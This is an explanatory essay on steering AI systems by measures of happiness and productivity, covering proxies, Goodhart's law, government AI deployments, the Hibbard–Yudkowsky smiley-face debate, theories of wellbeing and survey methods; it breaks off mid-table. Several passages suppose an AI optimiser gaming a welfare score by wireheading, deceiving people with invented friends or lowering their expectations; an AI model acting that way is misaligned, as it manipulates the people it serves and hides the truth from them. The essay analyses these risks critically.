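# Measuring whether people are happy and productive when an AI system steers by the measure

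## Steering by a measure of human welfare

A measure of human welfare is a number, or a set of numbers, that represents how well people's lives are going. Governments have used such measures for decades to judge their policies. In 2025 and 2026, several of them also gave artificial intelligence (AI) systems a part in decisions about medical treatment, public contracts and legislation. Such a system might one day receive a welfare measure as its goal, perhaps as an instruction to keep people happy and productive. It would need a number for happiness and a number for productivity, and its actions could change both numbers without improving anyone's life.

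### What the instruction leaves out

A human manager can act on "keep people happy and productive" by filling the gaps with common sense. Software that has to compare one action with another needs four more things:

- A definition. "Happy" could refer to affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are at a time, or to life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of their life as a whole, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. Neither is quite the same as wellbeing, which is how well a person's life is going for that person; philosophers dispute what wellbeing consists in. "Productive" usually refers to labour productivity, the value of output divided by the hours worked to produce it.
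- A measurement. Someone has to ask people how they are, or watch them, or infer it from records.
- A way of combining the two. A faster pace of work may raise output per hour and ruin people's evenings, so the system needs an exchange rate. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, shows how hard this is even in shopping. A buyer who cares about sustainability and safety would have to decide whether one matters three times as much as the other, or one and a half times, and whether the two add up at all.
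- A forecast of what each available action would do to the score.

*Happiness*, from the textbook AI Safety Book, defines a "general purpose wellbeing function" as a rule that scores every action available to an AI system by its effect on wellbeing. Its builders must decide how to weigh the pain of studying or exercise against later happiness, how much the happiness of future people counts, and how much risk to accept. The task is also large. The psychologist Paul Bloom estimates that a seventy-year life holds about half a billion waking moments, if the felt present lasts about three seconds.

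Researchers have built partial measures of human welfare. For one, they had people rate how pleasant written scenarios were, then trained a model to predict the ratings. In a runaway train scenario, the model gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits one person and −7.9 to letting it hit three, which seems a sensible ordering. But the AI Safety Book also reports a score of −6 for touching a coin to the prongs of a plugged-in charger, which is worse than the score for the train hitting one person. If both examples use the same scale, it can hardly measure the total harm to everyone involved.

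All of these steps rely on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure directly, as when a parent takes a child's temperature to find out whether the child has an infection. How far to trust a proxy depends on its validity and reliability. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale, for example, is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed, so a scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. A reliable measure can still be wrong, as when a scale always reads three kilograms too heavy.

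An optimising system searches for the actions that most raise a given score. Satellite navigation, for example, searches for the route with the shortest travel time. It will send drivers past a primary school at home time if that saves a minute, because the score does not account for children crossing the road.

### How governments came to steer by numbers

Economists developed gross domestic product (GDP) to measure what a country produces in a year. Politicians and the public later came to treat it as a measure of human progress, as Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*. That use assumes that growth raises everyone's income, that income can buy whatever matters to a good life, and that growth has no serious side effects. GDP leaves out most unpaid care and leisure, and it doesn't show who gets the gains. Extra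 working hours raise it even when family life suffers as a result.

The economist Richard Easterlin challenged the link between economic growth and better lives in 1974. In 1990 the United Nations stated that the purpose of development was human wellbeing, and its Human Development Index combined income, health and education in a single number. The largest push came in 2009, after the financial crisis, when a commission of 25 social scientists under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statisticians shift their emphasis from production to people's wellbeing. In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published guidelines for measuring subjective wellbeing, which covers people's own reports of their feelings, their satisfaction with life and their sense that life is worthwhile. Most later efforts, including a United Nations dashboard of 2026,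 show many indicators side by side.

Britain's official statistics are an example of the result. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) is part of a programme that covers 59 measures each year and seven headline measures each quarter. In September 2026 real GDP per head was up. The share of people with low life satisfaction was lower than five years earlier, though the earlier figure dates from the pandemic. Self-reported health had worsened, and the share of young people outside education, work and training had risen. About one person in four trusted the government.

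A reader of a dashboard can conclude that life in Britain got better, or that it didn't, by choosing which rows to stress. Burger and colleagues make this complaint about dashboards in general, and they propose making subjective wellbeing, mainly life satisfaction, the headline figure. People can use a dashboard while still disagreeing about how to weigh its rows, but an optimising system can't start work until someone has told it how to rank one set of results above another.

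### How much authority AI systems have now

No government has put an AI system in charge of its citizens' overall welfare. Current cases are narrower, and official titles don't reliably show who makes the decisions.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans. Its National Artificial Intelligence System was to join the Cabinet, and the boards of federal bodies and government companies, as an advisory member from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, whose 32 specialised advisers use an approved set of sources to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before ministers and recommend a course of action. At the same meeting ministers approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with AI support "within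 a governed framework". The Dubai Media Office's account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not define which steps a minister has to approve.

Outside the Cabinet, the UAE government wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office reported in May 2026 that ministers and heads of agencies lead the teams carrying out the change. The government will judge them partly on how fast they adopt it. The prime minister also expects AI to evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time, so if the same system does both, it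 will be evaluating the results of its own changes.

Albania gave an AI assistant, Diella, the title of minister in 2025, but its powers are smaller than the title suggests. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in public procurement as a goal for autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Two months later Prime Minister Edi Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the assessment of bids. People would still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. But a system that helps write the specification and assess the bids can shape much of the outcome before any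 official decides.

Since January 2026, a US pilot called WISeR has required doctors in six states to get advance approval for certain treatments that officials consider prone to fraud or waste. The pilot is part of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that these companies receive a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim.

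A human clinician must review every potential denial, so software alone cannot refuse a claim, and government auditors can penalise or remove companies that decide inaccurately, as the National Law Review explains. A company also gets nothing for a denial that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal, under the rules of CMS, which runs Medicare. In May 2026, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

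Officials want WISeR to reduce wasteful care, but they pay companies according to a proxy, the requests that do not turn into paid claims. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere over the first six months. Patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula does not distinguish between the two, so unless someone appeals or an audit catches the mistake, a company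 earns as much for refusing a useful injection as for refusing a useless one at the same price.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the signs of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that try to make people happy. He rejected fixed laws for machines because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. Instead, he wanted to give machines values through training. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more capable machines, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth. Hibbard saw that a machine maximising average happiness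 might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that this machine would aim at the outward signs of happiness. In May 2003 he wrote on a mailing list that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's criterion, and so would an immense number of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to produce them. Hibbard (2003) replied on the list that this described a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

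The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in an open letter that anyone able to build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could also build recognition that was better than ours and that no smiley face would fool. He pointed to a 2004 revision in which the machine keeps updating what it counts as happiness to match what people agree on. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky's machine was a contradiction because it was clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

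Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the machine would not be making a mistake. The program has no separate mind to inspect its goal and reject it if the results look silly. If the learned category of "smile" includes microscopic faces, then making them is success by the only standard the machine has.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* gives an example in which the training pictures show three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. These labels fit a rule that accepts only human smiles, but they also fit a rule that accepts both human smiles and molecular smiley faces, since none of the pictures showed a molecular face. People reject the second rule because of what they want from the machine, and the labels contain very little information about that.

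Hibbard had the stronger argument about perception. Current systems can easily tell a drawing from a person, and Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training text. But Hibbard's replies never answered the part of Yudkowsky's objection that a system can tell two things apart and still pursue a score that is the same for both.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error. He had by then restated the goal as people's long-term life satisfaction, and he acknowledged that the machine would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He called the smiley-face argument moot. For AI in government, this concession matters more than the smiley faces, because the problem does not depend on a misread face or a failure of recognition. Real people would have high satisfaction scores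 because the machine had made them easier to please.

### Learning from a measure and aiming at it

A statistical office that asks people about their life satisfaction is using a measure to learn. If the question is flawed, the office may reach a wrong conclusion, which does some harm. But its statisticians gain nothing from a higher score, so nobody is looking for errors that would raise it. They can also check the score against data on health, employment and trust.

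Using the same figure as a target changes the effect of its errors. An optimising system searches for anything that raises the score, whether it helps people or exploits a flaw in the question. People behave in much the same way. Heylighen gives the examples of teachers who drill pupils for a particular examination and researchers who split their findings into more and thinner papers once universities count publications. Social scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people use it as a target. The evidence that a life satisfaction question works well in a quarterly bulletin comes from conditions in which hardly anyone was trying to change the answer. Those conditions would no longer hold if an AI system were instructed to raise it.

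## What wellbeing is, and whether a contented person can be badly off

Suppose that nobody tampers with the life satisfaction question. An average of 8 out of 10 would still show that people are well off only if this argument holds:

1. People know how satisfied they are with their lives.
2. They report it sincerely.
3. Being satisfied with one's life is the same as being well off.

The first two premises depend on how well survey instruments work. The third is a claim about what wellbeing is. Social scientists often assume it, but few philosophers accept it without qualification.

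Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth can't be wellbeing itself, because it is good only as a means to something else. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The philosopher L. W. Sumner later proposed a theory that fits none of them neatly. An AI system built on one of these theories would collect different data from a system built on another.

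### Hedonism

Under hedonism, a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, valued each pleasure by its duration and intensity. On a graph of someone's feelings over time, wellbeing would be the area above the zero line minus the area below it.

Hedonism is most convincing about severe pain. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, gives the example of trigeminal neuralgia, which causes bursts of agonising pain without detectable injury. The pain makes a life worse even if it leads to nothing else. It is also hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it in any way.

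An AI system that used a hedonist measure of wellbeing would track affect from moment to moment, and it would have to learn how people react to their sensations as well as detect them. Sumner points out that some lobotomy patients report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. He also remembers welcoming the ache in his legs after his first marathon because it reminded him of what he had done. He concludes that what counts is suffering and enjoyment, meaning how much a person minds or likes an experience.

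Hedonism doesn't quite support premise 3 either, since satisfaction is a judgement rather than a feeling like pleasure. A campaigner in constant pain might rate her life 9 out of 10 because she is proud of it. A system designed only to maximize total pleasure might also resort to wireheading, the AI Safety Book's term for raising pleasure directly with electrodes or drugs while the rest of a person's life stays the same.

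### Desire theories

Under a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. They have to actually get it, so a woman who wants a faithful husband doesn't benefit from merely believing that she has one. The theory allows for people wanting very different lives. It also suited economists because they could observe choices, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure and to compare between people.

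The difficulty is deciding which desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* goes through four answers, each with a case that causes trouble for it:

- Present desires. A boy, furious that his mother has banned him from a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to fire it to punish her. He would plainly be better off putting it down.
- All desires over a lifetime, added up. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. An addict would satisfy thousands of extra desires and gain nothing from it.
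- Desires about the shape of one's whole life. These explain why the addict is worse off, since most people don't want to live as addicts. But an orphan raised in a monastery may choose to stay only because he has no idea what life outside is like.
- Desires the person would have if fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others take the case as a reason to reject the theory.

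Parfit's drug example is the most worrying of these for AI, because a system that counted satisfied desires could raise its score by giving people cravings that are easy to satisfy.

The system would also have to find out what people want. It could watch their choices, but somebody who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that an observer cannot separate a person's goals from the way the person acts on them using behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Asking people directly avoids some of this, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them.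 Nobody can directly observe what a person would want if fully informed.

### Objective goods and capabilities

Under an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Supporters of the theory have a good reply to desire theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that reply to Aristotle. People usually want to write a great novel because they think it would be worthwhile, rather than thinking it worthwhile because they want it.

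The capability approach of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has much in common with these theories, though it focuses on what people are free to do. Sen uses the word "functionings" for the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's surroundings. Sen has declined to fix a list, preferring to leave the choice to public debate.

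An AI system that measured wellbeing by objective goods would track health, schooling, friendship and so on, and somebody would have to decide which goods to include and how much weight to give each. Capabilities (what a person is able to do or be) are harder to measure than functionings (what the person actually does or is), because an option that nobody takes up may leave no record. Data showing that a woman stays at home may not show whether she turned down three jobs or her family forbade her to apply for any.

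Critics call objective-list theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories answer this by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. A system built on a hybrid theory would need evidence that a person has the good and that they enjoy or want it.

### Sumner's informed and autonomous happiness

Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, equates welfare with authentic happiness. A person is happy in this sense when they find the conditions of their life satisfying, and their happiness is authentic when it is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out the two conditions:

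- Information. The person's experience, in the parts of life that matter to them, doesn't rest on false beliefs. They know enough when no further information would change how they judge their life.
- Autonomy. Their experience isn't the product of coercion, indoctrination, exploitation or similar pressures.

Small children and animals, who cannot meet these conditions, can still have welfare through enjoyment and suffering alone.

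Sumner's theory keeps much of what makes life satisfaction attractive, because no outsider's list of what is good for people overrules the person's own judgment. But a high score obtained by lying to people doesn't count. An AI system that followed the theory would start from the ordinary life satisfaction question, and would then have to check what each person knew and how they came by their standards.

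### When a high score may mislead

In ordinary life these theories rarely disagree about what helps people. The AI researchers behind The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* found no agreed definition of wellbeing. They did find wide agreement that close relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and good feelings make lives better, and they recommend working with imperfect measures of these. That is sensible advice for somebody designing a tutoring app. A powerful optimising system is a different matter, because it could make common the unusual cases in which the theories come apart. Three people in such cases might all give their lives a 9:

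| Theory | A person living in a perfect simulation | A deprived person who has learned to want little | A person whose friends and family only pretend to love them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Well off | Well off, if daily life feels good | Well off |
| Desire theories | Badly off, if they wanted real friends and achievements | Well off by present desires, perhaps not by informed ones | Badly off, if they wanted real love |
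| Objective goods | Lacks real friendship, knowledge and achievement | May lack health, schooling or freedom | Lacks real friendship |
| Sumner | Depends on their verdict once they know the truth | Badly placed to judge, if oppression shaped their standards | Depends on their verdict once they know the truth |

### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and believe the experiences were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. Refusing would be a mistake if all that mattered were how life feels from the inside.

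People's refusal to plug into a machine that simulates a pleasant life doesn't prove that plugging in would be bad for them, because a popular choice can still be wrong. The better argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, is that people refuse because contact with reality matters to them, and the best explanation for why it matters is that such contact really is good for them.

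Felipe De Brigard tested a rival explanation in 2010 by reversing Nozick's story. He asked students, in groups of just 24, to imagine learning that they were already inside a machine and to choose whether to leave. Only three of the 24 chose reality when it meant a maximum security prison, as Weijers (2013) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. The group split evenly when real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In Weijers's own test of Nozick's original story, 66 of 79 students chose reality.

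De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, compares it to an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about one in ten swapped when given the chance. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that such biases undermine Nozick's conclusion.

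The prison version is poor evidence for this, since a person could value reality highly and still not want to spend life in a cell. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half the group turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But leaving the machine may also have meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. In a version close to Nozick's, 42% of 140 people thought it best to enter the machine. The share was 68% among 101 other people, whose version added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

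Much of what people want from reality seems to be the other people in it. This is still a problem for hedonism, because in both versions the machine supplied convincing and even improved copies of those people. Participants who refused to enter only when their real friends would stay outside apparently cared about more than how friendship feels. Some may have been thinking of the friends they would abandon, although the question told them to ignore this.

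Weijers also asked students to choose on behalf of a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% chose the machine for him. Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine offered Boris far more pleasure, so people could value reality and still think the extra pleasure worth more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

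Rowland gave no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. The missing option probably didn't produce the result, because only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. But in this version choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters had a reason to choose it, in case they were wrong. Most people apparently give reality some weight, but the experiment cannot show how much.

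People also seem less troubled by artificial feelings than by an artificial world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill in 2018, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill would transform how people felt but not how they perceived the world, so it is closer than the machine to the euphoria drug in Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. Many people might accept such a drug if an AI system offered it.

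### Wanting less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, desires that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. The fox no longer feels frustrated, but only because it has stopped wanting the grapes. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberate adjustment, as when a dancer with a bad knee thinks it over and decides to teach.

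Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have been poor or dominated all their lives may learn to expect little and take pleasure in whatever comes their way. Their scores can then be high because they have adjusted to bad conditions. A government that trusted the scores might move money from contented labourers to richer people who complain more.

Petersen quotes Sumner's list of people who may be content yet badly off, which includes "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife". Sumner thinks the problem is that they "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", even if they are not wrong about any fact.

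But discounting all adaptation would be a mistake. A man who goes blind and builds a new life around music has also changed his desires to fit his circumstances, and he would be right to resent being told that his happiness doesn't count. He and the labourer may give the same score and have both given up earlier hopes, but they differ in how the change came about, including who caused it and what alternatives they had. If an AI system lowered people's expectations in order to satisfy them, which is close to the error Hibbard admitted in 2012, those people would be nearer to the labourer.

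### Happiness that rests on a falsehood

The usual example of deceived happiness is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's businessman, who dies believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children pretended to love him because they wanted the car, the town pretended to respect him because it wanted his donations, and his partner was stealing from the firm. An AI system could similarly deceive lonely people by inventing friends who write to them every day. If nobody ever found out, their satisfaction scores would rise and stay high.

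Sumner would not count the businessman's happiness as welfare while the deception lasts. If he learned the truth, he could decide that his life had been a farce, or that it had been a good life anyway, and Sumner would accept either judgment.

Petersen doubts that the example proves much. Readers know that such a deception would normally come to light and cause great pain, so they may be reacting to pain that the story rules out. The businessman might also have preferred not to know. Petersen then offers a case against Sumner's information condition. A stranger holds a gun to your head, says he will shoot on the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so the condition implies, very implausibly, that those seconds did not count as bad for you, at least until you learned the truth and judged them for yourself.

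Sumner's theory also has a problem when people change their minds about how their lives have gone. A person might learn the truth about their twenties at 40 and decide that those years went badly, then decide at 60 that they went well, knowing the same facts but holding different values. Petersen finds nothing in the theory that settles which judgment counts.

The toy gun case suggests revising Sumner's theory so that feelings based on a falsehood count for something and informed feelings count for more. Petersen considers this and notes that Sumner would then have to stop treating information and autonomy as necessary for welfare. That concession seems worth making. Premise 3 would also have to change, to say that being satisfied is only part of being well off, though usually a good sign of the rest.

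### The charge of paternalism

Doubting that a contented person is well off can sound arrogant. If a woman says that her life is going well, it isn't clear what entitles a philosopher, an official or an AI system to tell her that it isn't. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites earlier experiments that give some grounds for this worry. People who could intervene in others' choices tended to push them towards what they themselves preferred. People who shared their own data, for instance, tended to believe that others wanted to share theirs. The designers of a wellbeing measure could likewise mistake their own preferences for those of a whole population.

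But doubting a person's score doesn't require taking over their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so somebody could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference. A government that doubts the labourer's score of 9 can offer him schooling, credit or legal help, which he is free to refuse. Objective list theorists can also put autonomy on the list, and the AI Safety Book suggests that they would then rarely conclude that imposing an experience improves someone's life.

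The charge is also much weaker when the system has shaped a person's judgement of her own life. If it has spent years lowering a woman's expectations, accepting her rating of 9 out of respect for her judgement means accepting the result of the system's own influence.

### What a survey answer cannot reveal

Two people who both answer 8 may differ in everything Sumner cares about. One may know the main facts of her life and have chosen it from several alternatives, while the other may have grown up in a sect that controls what he reads. Asking a second question would help only a little, because a deceived man cannot report that he is deceived, and someone raised to believe that she deserves little may sincerely say that her values are her own.

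A researcher could test the information condition for a single fact, such as the state of a pension fund, by telling people the fact and asking them again. But Sumner's standard is that no further information would change the person's judgement, and nobody could finish checking that. Petersen goes further and argues that, on Sumner's theory, none of us can tell whether our lives contain welfare right now. The autonomy condition is even harder to test, because Sumner never says exactly what autonomy is. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that the two conditions make welfare extremely subjective, which would leave outsiders little to check a person's verdict against.

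Partial evidence is still available, mostly from outside the survey. Investigators can find out whether people could take other jobs, whether they can leave a marriage or a town, and whether anyone controls the news they see. These are close to the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum would measure anyway. An AI system judged only on satisfaction scores would have no reason to collect this evidence, and it might score higher if people never learned some of these facts.

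## How happiness and life satisfaction are measured

Statisticians measure how people feel in several ways, nearly all of which involve asking for a number. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Countries agree much less on how to ask about feelings and purpose.

### Judging life as a whole

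In the 1960s the American psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top step was the best possible life for them and the bottom step the worst, and to say which step they were currently on. The polling company Gallup uses this question, known as the Cantril ladder, around the world. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers, although the question doesn't mention happiness.

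Statistical offices mostly ask a plainer question. The version in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", where 0 means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied". The words "these days" are meant to draw out a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. Offices report the average and the share of people who answer 4 or lower, which counts as low life satisfaction. The OECD recommends this question for surveys that have room for only one on subjective wellbeing.

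Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks almost the same question. The average answer was 7.5 in the first three months of 2026, down from 7.7 in the same months of 2019. World Wellbeing Movement's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) calls this 0.2-point fall "quite substantial". For comparison, people who become widowed or unemployed report an average drop of 0.7 points.

The way the question reaches people also affects their answers. The ONS found that people give more positive answers by telephone than face to face, and it asks about wellbeing early in the interview so that questions about health or work don't colour the replies. Its two main surveys show how much the method may matter:

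- In the survey behind the headline figures, which relies on interviewers, 4.9% of adults had low life satisfaction and 23.6% had high anxiety in late 2025, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026).
- In February 2026 the ONS (2026) put the same questions to people in a survey that they mostly fill in online. This time 11% had low life satisfaction and 33% had high anxiety.

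Life in Britain surely did not become twice as bad over one winter. Some people may find it easier to admit unhappiness to a web form than to an interviewer. But the two surveys also reach different people, and only 41% of those sampled answered the February one, so the gap can't all be attributed to the method.

### Recording feelings

Affect is harder to capture because it changes from hour to hour. The simplest approach is to ask about yesterday. The ONS asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how happy and how anxious they felt. The OECD uses nine questions, asking people how much of the day they felt happy, calm, joyful, worried, sad, angry, tired or stressed, and whether they smiled or laughed a lot.

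Analysts can combine the nine answers into an affect balance, which is the average of the pleasant items minus the average of the unpleasant ones. Someone who averages 6 on the pleasant items and 3 on the unpleasant ones has a balance of +3 on a scale from −10 to +10.

A person asked about yesterday may have had an unusual day, such as a funeral or a wedding. The OECD therefore advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000, so that unusual days average out. This is one reason the OECD (2025) replaced the questions about yesterday in its short core set with one about average physical or psychological pain over the past seven days. The OECD says pain is only an example of affect and can't stand in for the rest. A government that adopted the core set as its target would have no direct measure of joy, boredom or anger.

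Experience sampling asks people how they feel at the time, which avoids most of the problem of memory. In a 2021 pilot by Canada's statistical office, a phone app prompted people up to five times a day for thirty days. Each time they reported how happy, anxious, relaxed, focused or in control of their emotions they felt. Taking part requires a lot of effort, and the people willing to answer up to 150 prompts may not be typical.

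The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in 2004. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and report what they did, who was with them and how they felt. The American Time Use Survey has used a shorter version that asks about three randomly chosen episodes. In the OECD's version, people keep a diary of the whole day and rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).

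Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger used such diaries to calculate a U-index, where U stands for "unpleasant". It is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is an unpleasant one. (The OECD's 2025 text describes it as the share of time with positive feelings, which must be a slip.) With a single rating for each activity, it becomes the share of time rated below zero. Take a woman who is awake for 16 hours:

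| Activity | Hours | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 2 | −2 |
| Working | 8 | +1 |
| Housework | 1 | −1 |
| Time with family and friends | 5 | +2 |

Three of her 16 hours are unpleasant, so her U-index is about 19%. Her average rating, weighted by time, is +0.81. If her commute gets worse and she rates it −3, her average falls to +0.69, but her U-index stays at 19% because it ignores how unpleasant the bad hours are. The advantage of the index is that people only need to tell pleasant time from unpleasant time, so differences in how they use the numbers matter less.

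### Asking about purpose

The ONS and the OECD also ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. A parent who was up all night with a sick child might give a low score for yesterday's happiness but a high score on this question.

The wording has caused trouble in translation, with people in some languages thinking the question was about their achievements or about whether there was any point in doing anything. But the OECD found good reason to keep it, because the answers measure something distinct from life satisfaction, and people with a stronger sense of meaning tend to live longer and develop fewer chronic illnesses. Good health also makes it easier to do worthwhile things, so this link doesn't show that purpose protects health.

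The ONS tells analysts not to combine its four questions on satisfaction, purpose, happiness and anxiety into one score, because each matters in its own right. To give an AI system a single goal, someone would have to combine the scores anyway or pick one of the four.

### Evidence that the answers carry information

Happiness has no physical unit to check scores against, but researchers can check whether people give similar answers when asked again. In a study published in 2008, Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the balance of feelings from day reconstruction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second exactly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

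Some of the women's lives will have changed in those two weeks, so the true reliability is probably a little higher. Even so, these figures suggest that life satisfaction scores are much more reliable for groups than for individuals, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of people. If an AI system changed one woman's working hours because her score had dropped from 7 to 6, it might well be reacting to random error.

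Researchers can also check people's ratings of their own wellbeing against other people's impressions. In 2009 Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack combined 44 samples in which friends, relatives or other informants had rated a person's wellbeing. The average correlation with the person's own rating was 0.42. Informants evidently see some of what the person reports, though they could also share the person's mistakes.

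A third check is whether people's ratings predict what they do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, argue that this is better evidence than brain scans. Researchers usually find "happiness" in part of the brain by matching scans to people's reported happiness, which assumes that the reports mean something. Leaving a job or a marriage is a difficult step that reveals dissatisfaction without relying on another questionnaire.

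They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. For each action, they compared two statistical models. One used a person's satisfaction with that part of life a year earlier, as a single number. The other used a set of facts that included income, employment, education, marital status and region. The table gives the share of variation that each model explained, with the satisfaction model first:

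| Action in the following year | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
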